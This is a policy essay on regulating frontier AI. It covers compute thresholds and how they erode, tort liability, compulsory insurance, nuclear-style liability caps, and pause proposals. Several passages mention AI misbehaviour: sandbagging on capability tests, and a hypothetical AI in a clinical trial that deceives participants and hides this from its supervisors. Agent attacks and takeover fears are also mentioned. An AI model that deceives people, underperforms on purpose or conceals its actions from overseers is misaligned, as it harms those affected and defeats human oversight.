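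Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, because later stages such as fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put far more compute into those stages. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages. A ranking by compute would therefore have put the more capable model lower. Epoch expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute again.

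California rightly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards its compute total, but Hooker's other questions about counting remain open. For example, the law doesn't specify whether to add up the compute of several models that check each other's work in one product. The biological threshold in the executive order was even easier to avoid, since a developer could keep biological data below half of the training material so that the higher general limit applied instead.

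### When the same ability needs less compute

Better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}.$$

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, close to what Epoch AI's researchers estimated for language models in 2024, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At a factor of six, this takes about 15 months. An ability that took $10^{26}$ operations when California's law came into force in January 2026 would take $10^{25}$ by early 2028, or by the spring of 2027 at the faster rate. A company that trained such a model, and nothing larger, would have no obligations under the state laws.

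Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, a $70 million training run would cost about $4 million two years later, an amount many startups could raise.

Whether this defeats the threshold depends on which risks concern regulators. A fixed threshold still works for unknown abilities in the most advanced models, because frontier training runs keep growing and regulators will have had two years to study an ability before small companies can copy it. But if regulators worry about one particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, the threshold stops covering models with that ability just as more people can afford to train them. California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier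 may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

Lowering the threshold at the same pace would keep it tied to the same ability, but with threefold progress each year, a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to about $10^{24}$ within four years. It might then cover a great many small companies and university laboratories, which it was meant to spare. Regulators could lower it more slowly if society adapts in the meantime, for example if DNA suppliers screen their orders better.

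Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when people run it. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that such reasoning could make a model below the training threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times more computation. Regulators could try to count computation at run time as well, but the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, so the developer could not know it in advance. Ord suggests that adding a second, smaller threshold might save the use of compute thresholds.

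The cost of run-time computing gives some protection, because a lone criminal will find it harder to use an ability that costs thousands of dollars each time than one that any copy of the model offers for a few cents. It gives little protection against a hostile state, or against an accident at the developer itself, which has more computing power than anyone else.

Distillation takes even less compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student acquires many of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered student models trained on frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition uses only the $10^{26}$ test. In Europe, the Commission can still classify a student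 model by its capabilities, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also stay outside the state laws. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute the company itself used, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who downloads a published frontier model and trains away its refusals therefore has no duties under the California law, unless they also train a frontier model of their own.

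### Three conditions for technology-specific rules

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) generally oppose rules based on technical specifications. One of their examples is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique for altering DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be as risky or riskier. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical specifications only if rules about uses and outcomes are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harms.

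Catastrophes meet the first condition, because rules about outcomes may come too late to prevent them. Wang and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and reactors in advance. A compute threshold would be the wrong tool for discrimination in hiring or lending, because a regulator can examine the decisions and order a remedy.

Catastrophic risk is harder to attribute to training compute, because much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in getting materials and doing laboratory work. A model's danger comes from what it can do, and a training run of $10^{26}$ operations only indicates that the model should be examined. High training compute is a good enough reason to make a developer test its model, but a poor reason to restrict the model without test results.

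Whether a compute threshold does more good than harm also depends on the duties it triggers. Wang and colleagues fear that a threshold could catch harmless compute-intensive projects, such as climate models. The laws in force largely avoid this by covering only general-purpose models. Companies also have little reason to copy the seed producers. With the same training methods, less compute means a worse model, and hardly any company would accept that to save a few million dollars in paperwork and testing. If crossing the threshold meant waiting a year for a licence, companies would have a strong incentive to rely on distillation and run-time reasoning instead of more training compute.

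### Capability, spending or revenue

The most direct replacement for compute would be a capability threshold, which imposes duties on the developer of any model that can do something dangerous. Regulators would find it hard to decide whom to regulate this way, because they would need to know which models to test before any results exist. Tests also happen only during or after training. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score, a company can make its model look less capable by choosing tests it will fail, and a model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Capability tests are more useful as a second stage, after compute has identified the models worth testing. California requires large developers to define capability thresholds in their safety plans, although each company chooses its own.

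Another option is effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. If a developer's methods were ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, its $10^{25}$ operations would count as $10^{26}$. In principle, this would correct for the drift, but researchers haven't agreed how to measure efficiency, and publishing the figure could reveal a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

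Hooker recommends a moving threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models on several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 or 10%. The EU's poverty-risk line moves in a similar way because it is set at 60% of median income. A simpler version would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that this would cover 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, which would keep regulators' workload steady. But a relative rule would always cover some models, even if none were dangerous, and would stop covering models that are still dangerous as the frontier advances. Developers may also not know before training where their models will rank.

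A law can also select developers by how much they spend. The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

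Revenue is easy to check and shows whether a company can afford the duties, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train the largest model in the world and owe only the basic duties. The test also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would take on the heavier duties only in January 2028. New York's change means companies now face the same test in both states, but it left a gap that a spending test would have closed. Legislators could close it by applying the heavier duties to companies that meet either the revenue test or a spending test.

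California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over tests of capability. In Europe the Commission can change the threshold itself, but in California only the legislature can act on the recommendations. If methods improve threefold a year, each year the legislature waits triples the capability-adjusted compute that a developer can use without having any duties under the law.

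## Can liability and compulsory insurance replace rules?

A compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, and a list of required tests can become outdated too. Liability avoids this problem because nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous or what their developers should do about it. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Many sceptics of regulation prefer this approach. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer advises governments to leave most of the problems that new technologies cause to the courts and existing law.

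Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages and could halve that by spending $10 million on monitoring. It will buy the monitoring even if no rule requires it. Another developer might get the same result from a $2 million change to its training methods, and it will do that instead. A rule requiring monitoring would make the second developer spend five times as much as necessary. Liability is therefore cost-effective, at least in theory.

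In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified when liability works better than regulation and when it doesn't. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than regulators about their own risks. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, or when they would often escape lawsuits because victims can't tell who injured them. Shavell thought most dangerous activities call for a mixture of the two.

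AI developers clearly know more about their models than any regulator does, although they may not know how dangerous those models are. The running costs of regulation matter less than usual, since a regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch. Developers might also escape lawsuits, because after an engineered epidemic investigators might never find out whether the attacker had used a model, or which one. The biggest difficulty with liability is that developers could not pay for the worst harms, which would cost more than any company is worth.

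### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. This is close to an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a court applies it after the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person who blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger, who must both pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were.

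Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Strict liability for defective products might apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Most of the early lawsuits concern chatbots and vulnerable users. A federal court in Florida let one against Character Technologies go ahead in 2025, and the parties settled it and four related cases in January 2026. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue developers on product-liability principles.

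The EU has moved further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim without proving carelessness. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect if a company withholds evidence. But only individuals can claim, and a company can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter a great deal for a new kind of AI failure. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

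*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues for strict liability partly on practical grounds. Courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where the experts disagree. Developers would also gain from anything that prevents harm, whereas negligence requires only established safety practices, so they gain little by inventing better ones.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because a developer receives only part of the benefit from its models. If it must pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that does far more good than damage. For example, a model that finds software flaws will help some attackers but may help defenders more. He also doubts that courts could clearly define "abnormally dangerous" capabilities, since the skill of finding a flaw in simple code differs only by degree from the skill of bringing down a power grid. Weil answers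 that governments can reward the benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes, without letting developers impose risks on others for free. Those rewards would be better targeted, but governments would have to judge which models deserve the money, and liability was appealing because it avoided that judgement.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could also leave the people it protects worse off, if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This concern is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, because no household can insure against a catastrophe.

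### When the harm is larger than the company

Both kinds of liability weaken when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. For example, a company might be worth $500 billion and have a 1% chance of causing a disaster with its next model.

| Size of the disaster | Most the company can pay | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
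| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Human extinction | Nothing | $39 trillion for American lives alone | Nothing from lawsuits |

The company would bear at most a twentieth of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster. Society should be willing to pay up to $100 billion to remove the risk, but a company that considers only its own losses would refuse to pay $6 billion. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

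Some AI companies are worth more than this. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive opinion site, cites a report that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. On paper, a company worth that much could pay for a fifth of a $10 trillion harm, rather than a twentieth. But an AI company's value rests mostly on profits that investors expect later, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe would lose those prospects. Victims could collect only what was left, and limited liability protects the shareholders' other property.

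The people who run these companies could sensibly take risks that are bad for the world, even though they don't want to die. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2024), Weil, a law professor, illustrates this with a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the gamble costs humanity $80 billion on average. The company expects to make $50 billion from it, so the world should turn it down unless the company's customers gain at least another $30 billion. But an executive could sensibly accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is lower than the risk of a long car journey.

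Negligence can work better than strict liability for a company in this position. Suppose a $4 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the company's expected payment from $5 billion to $2 billion, saving it less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so spending the $4 billion would save it the full $5 billion. Ramakrishnan counts this as a reason to prefer negligence. The advantage disappears if a court wouldn't have known to require the precaution, which is quite likely in a new field. Neither rule would make the company spend $6 billion on a precaution, because its expected payment is only $5 billion without one.

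### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil's proposal tries to avoid the problem by charging developers before a catastrophe happens. It combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses. When a system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the failure suggests that the harm could easily have been much worse, the court would increase the damages by the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

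Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, fails to recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives people into joining. It hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants then suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

$$0.002 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$2\ \text{billion},$$

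so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

American courts would struggle with this award. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI failure could prove. The award is also 200 times the actual loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the loss would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples, and that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit, so the proposal might depend on persuading the Supreme Court that a catastrophe that nearly happened counts as part of the harm.

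The jury also has to estimate the 0.2%. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but he thinks every policy against AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury would at least know how the system had failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance would not. He tells Filan that errors by individual juries are tolerable as long as juries aren't biased on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

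The comparison with regulators is only partly right, because a regulator using break-even analysis only has to judge whether a risk is above some level, while a jury has to estimate the probability itself. If the jury settles on 0.2%, the award is $2 billion, and if it settles on 2%, the award is $20 billion. Nobody can check whether juries are biased about an event that has never happened. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of items a failure matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers this formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one that left juries less discretion.

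The proposal also depends on how often near misses happen. Let $E$ be the expected harm from the catastrophe and $w$ the chance that the system first causes a smaller harm that leads to a lawsuit. For the developer to pay $E$ on average, the award has to be

$$D = \frac{E}{w}.$$

If the clinical-trial failure had a 10% chance of happening, a $2 billion award would cost the developer only $200 million on average, so the right award would be $20 billion. If the chance were 0.4%, the right award would be $500 billion, the whole value of the company in the table. If near misses are rarer than that, the company is judgment-proof again. The worked example leaves out this adjustment, though Weil describes spreading the expected harm across the cases that courts can compensate in the interview. He also concedes that his scheme works badly if "warning shots" are unlikely.

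Developers might respond to punitive damages by preventing the smaller harms that serve as warning shots, while leaving catastrophe about as likely as before. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making the damages depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also have prevented the larger one. A company would pay little extra if a badly designed form misled patients, but a lot if its AI system deliberately deceived the people supervising it.

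Ramakrishnan argues that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, since anything they find may become evidence in a lawsuit. The effect could be stronger under Weil's scheme, because an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would practically determine the size of the award. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers look for risks, which no change in the liability rules would give them. I think this is the best argument for combining liability with compulsory testing.

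The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, adopts only the first part of the package. It would make developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, injure 500, cause over $1 billion of property damage or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims could recover full damages from any developer who contributed to the model, including one who published the weights within the previous five years. Companies that only use the model would be exempt.

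The bill has neither an insurance requirement nor damages for near misses, so a $10 trillion disaster would still bankrupt the developer and leave most victims unpaid. It would help most with harms between about $1 billion and the value of the developers involved. A single state could affect the whole industry by passing it, because it would apply to any model that people in that state can use. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law and AI fellow at the University of Texas, fears that differing state liability rules will stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, but the paper disputes his conclusion. The bill's high harm thresholds partly address that concern, since few small developers could train a model capable of that much harm.

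### What an insurer would add

If a developer's managers think the danger is imaginary, they won't expect a lawsuit over it, so liability won't change what they do. Compulsory insurance brings in an insurer, which has to take the danger seriously. In the Filan interview, Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover a model needs instead of whether to license it. The model could then be released if an insurer would sell that cover at a price the developer could afford.

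Insurance rewards safety through its price. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 billion, and the insurer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. The cover costs at least $100 million a year. If better containment halves the chance and the insurer can verify this, the price falls by $50 million a year, and the developer will spend up to that much on containment. If the insurer can't tell good containment from bad, it charges the same price for both and the incentive is gone. Cover can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes.

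*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares insurers with the auditors that several AI laws rely on. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money. American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment in the 1890s for this reason, and car insurers fund crash-safety ratings today. Weil thinks insurers could start by basing premiums on what they can observe, such as training compute, test results and how widely a model is used, and charge more where the evidence is limited. Policies would run for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to publish the weights.

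Weil accepts that this works only for what he calls the insurable layer. Suppose the same model also has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but an insurer whose payout is capped at $10 billion would add only $10 million to the premium, a thousandth of the expected harm. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep targeted public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He hopes that precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and containment, will also make the largest catastrophes less likely.

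Insurance makes companies bear the costs of their risks only if they are liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed this out to advisers in California who had suggested that insurance alone would be enough. If a company owes victims nothing, its insurer has no claims to pay.

### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry could owe and required operators to buy insurance. At first private insurers supplied $60 million of cover, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Reactor owners later took over the government's share.

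Today the operator of a large US reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every US operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, with no more than about $25 million of that due in any year. With about 95 reactors and a 5% surcharge for legal costs, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability for one accident. Congress has promised to consider further compensation above the cap, but no federal fund pays out automatically. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to the end of 2065.

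Europe's version is smaller but involves governments directly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

The American system has a good record but has faced few disasters. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the second layer has never paid anything. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), several times the American cap.

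In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes copying much of this for frontier AI. Developers would face strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophic loss. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, which would avoid long disputes about who should pay. The law would cap the liability, and developers would have to insure up to the cap.

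Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so developers would bear more of the risk than they do now if lawmakers capped liability well above that limit and required insurance up to the cap. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make anyone more careful, since the extra liability would mostly lead companies to reduce their activity. He also worries about a winner's curse, in which the developer most likely to win the race is the one that most underestimates the danger. Compulsory insurance would make that developer pay for the risk even though it underestimates it.

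Trout's most interesting evidence is that nuclear insurers work to prevent accidents as well as paying claims. The insurers pool their money in one organisation, which sends engineers to inspect plants and shares the findings with its customers. The operators' own insurance company requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Every operator had a reason to support this, because an accident at one plant would have turned the public against all of them. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly but doesn't claim they could replace regulation. The nuclear industry's inspectors worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant.

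Weil rejected the Price-Anderson model in 2024, arguing that it makes the public carry the worst losses. He thought this was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so he wanted developers to bear the extreme risks as well. His disagreement with Trout is smaller than it seems, since neither proposal can make a bankrupt company pay. By July 2026 Weil was himself recommending one part of the act, shared liability, under which every frontier developer would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. For losses above that, he would have the government share the cost, as it does for terrorist attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which limits total payments to $100 billion a year.

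Sharing liability works less well for AI than for reactors. Five developers that each owed up to $100 billion could raise $500 billion, far more than the nuclear industry could but only a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss. An AI catastrophe would probably also wreck the value of all five companies just when they had to pay. The incentive to watch each other may be worth more than the money, but a small group of rivals that police each other might use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out.

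### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurers were moving away from AI while these proposals appeared. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's error. Insurance depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time, and a flaw in a widely used model would cause many of them to have one at once.

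Standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year, but that few policies contain them so far. Most AI risk still falls under older policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Aon puts the share at more than 90%.

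Insurers have also begun to sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, has backing from the Lloyd's of London market. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some of the new policies also exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which might rule out every frontier model.

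In its filing for a public share sale, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic also warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil's 2024 estimate that ordinary liability policies cover at most about $10 billion therefore seems too high for AI.

Because of this shortage, a mandate could stop some developers from operating. If a state required $10 billion of cover tomorrow, a developer that couldn't buy it would have to set aside $10 billion of its own money or stop. The largest companies could probably set the money aside. For everyone else, the requirement would amount to a moratorium until insurers were ready, and its length would depend on the insurance market as well as on the danger. Weil is comfortable with this when a developer's own practices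 make its premium too high, because the system is then steering it away from activities that aren't worth their risks. That is fair if the price reflects the risk. But if insurers refuse because they have never seen such a claim, the requirement could stop a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. A mandate that started near what the market can supply and rose on a published schedule would avoid the worst of this and give insurers a reason to build expertise.

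None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois requires developers to carry insurance. The FRONTIER Act in the House would require audits, and Weil suggests amending it to connect the auditors to insurers. The Common Dreams essay proposes that Congress go further and require a federal licence for any public share sale by a frontier developer, with insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the company could plausibly do. Some people in the industry have called for the government to backstop the largest losses. Unless developers were charged for that protection, it would subsidise risk.

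### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers have covered things with no track record, including the first satellites. Catastrophic AI risk is harder to insure because underwriters may not be able to list what could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest writing possible disasters as stories and asking underwriters to price each one.

The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one exercise, they had to suppose that a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta had spread radioactive caesium over the city, and to estimate what they would owe for property, lost business and injured workers. No such attack had ever taken place. In the AI version, an agency would write a detailed scenario, such as an attack with a chemical weapon that a model had helped to design, and underwriters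 would estimate its probability as well as its cost. The agency would publish the combined estimate, then repeat the exercise with a new scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to stay independent of each other.

The combined estimate is a simple sum. If scenario $k$ happens $\lambda_k$ times a year on average and causes an average loss of $\xi_k$, the expected yearly loss is

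$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, \xi_k.$$

Suppose underwriters expect a $20 billion cyberattack once in 200 years and a $500 billion epidemic once in 1,000 years. The expected loss is $600 million a year, $100 million from cyberattacks and $500 million from epidemics. An insurer whose policy stops at $10 billion would count only $60 million of that, $50 million for cyberattacks and $10 million for epidemics. So the estimates may be more useful to regulators than to insurers, since the $600 million belongs in a break-even calculation even though no premium will ever include all of it.

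Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each new story about a possible disaster moves it from the third group to the second. Writing these stories is better than relying on past losses alone, because there have been none from an AI catastrophe. It can also calm exaggerated fears, because a writer who has to spell out every step may find that some steps are very unlikely. But insurers can't use it to price a disaster that nobody has imagined, and few underwriters in 2025 would have received a story like the attack on Hugging Face.

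In the terrorism exercise, too, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they can do from buildings, wages and medical bills. Carpenter and colleagues add probabilities, for which underwriters have hardly more evidence than anyone else. The underwriters' advantage is that they may have to pay if they are wrong, though only up to the policy limit.

### Which harms the two tools reach

Liability works best for harms that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for, such as bank accounts emptied by a faulty agent or hundreds of patients injured by a bad medical system. For these, strict liability with some compulsory insurance might do as well as detailed rules and would leave developers freer to choose their precautions. The case for relying on liability weakens as the possible harm approaches the value of the company.

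Liability has other limits. If a terrorist uses a model in an attack, a court may decide that the terrorist, not the developer, caused the harm, unless a statute like the Future of Life Institute's settles the question. Weil doubts that developers liable for theft could keep out a powerful state's hackers, and accepts that some security rules and government help may be necessary. He also accepts that a company can't be liable for racing. If a developer publishes a model, its rivals hurry in response, and one of them releases something dangerous as a result, no court would trace the harm back to the first developer.

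The attack on Hugging Face shows how much liability depends on the kind of loss. American negligence law gives only narrow protection against purely financial losses, so a hacked company that suffered no physical damage might have a weak claim. Product liability would be little help either, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and hadn't sold them. Weil's punitive damages are meant for near misses like this one, but a legislature that wanted to use them would first have to give the victim a right to sue.

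Rules also make liability work better. Breaking a safety regulation usually counts as negligence in itself, and ignoring an official standard is at least evidence of it, as Weil tells Filan. Incident reports can show victims whom to sue, and test results give juries and insurers firmer evidence than the testimony of rival experts. Damages could also make up for fines that are too small, such as California's $1 million maximum. Weil therefore asks legislators to state in any new AI law that it doesn't displace the right to sue. Without such a clause, a judge might decide that a modest duty to publish a safety plan had replaced liability for a disaster.

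## What would a pause cost, and what would it buy?

Liability lets developers build anything they are prepared to answer for in court, whereas a pause temporarily removes that freedom. A pause is the hardest of the disputed measures to evaluate, because people use the word for anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to a worldwide ban.

### What people are asking for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. If the companies refused, governments were to step in. The pause would have been fairly narrow, since everyone could have kept using GPT-4 and training smaller models. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced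 a halt.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a moratorium, since it sets no end date. Signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill would also ban superintelligence until conditions are met. Such a ban would in principle spare ordinary AI, but officials would have to decide beforehand which training runs might produce a superintelligence, and cautious officials would stop many that wouldn't. The Ocasio-Cortez bill on data centres is blunter because it would stop construction whatever the buildings were for, yet companies could still train any model they liked in their existing data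 centres.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories say the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so the government could grant the entire request without delaying any model.

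In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. He also fears that more capable agents will repeat the Hugging Face attack. Within six to 12 months, he writes, a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

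Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

In November, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Yet under the legislation he proposes, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Officials could extend the wait, and could also stop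 a company from training or using a model that lacked the protections its abilities called for.

If a new generation of models took 26 weeks to build, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 39 weeks at most and slow progress by up to a third. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would slow progress by up to 7%. The developer could still sell the new model during the wait, so customers would lose only some later improvements.

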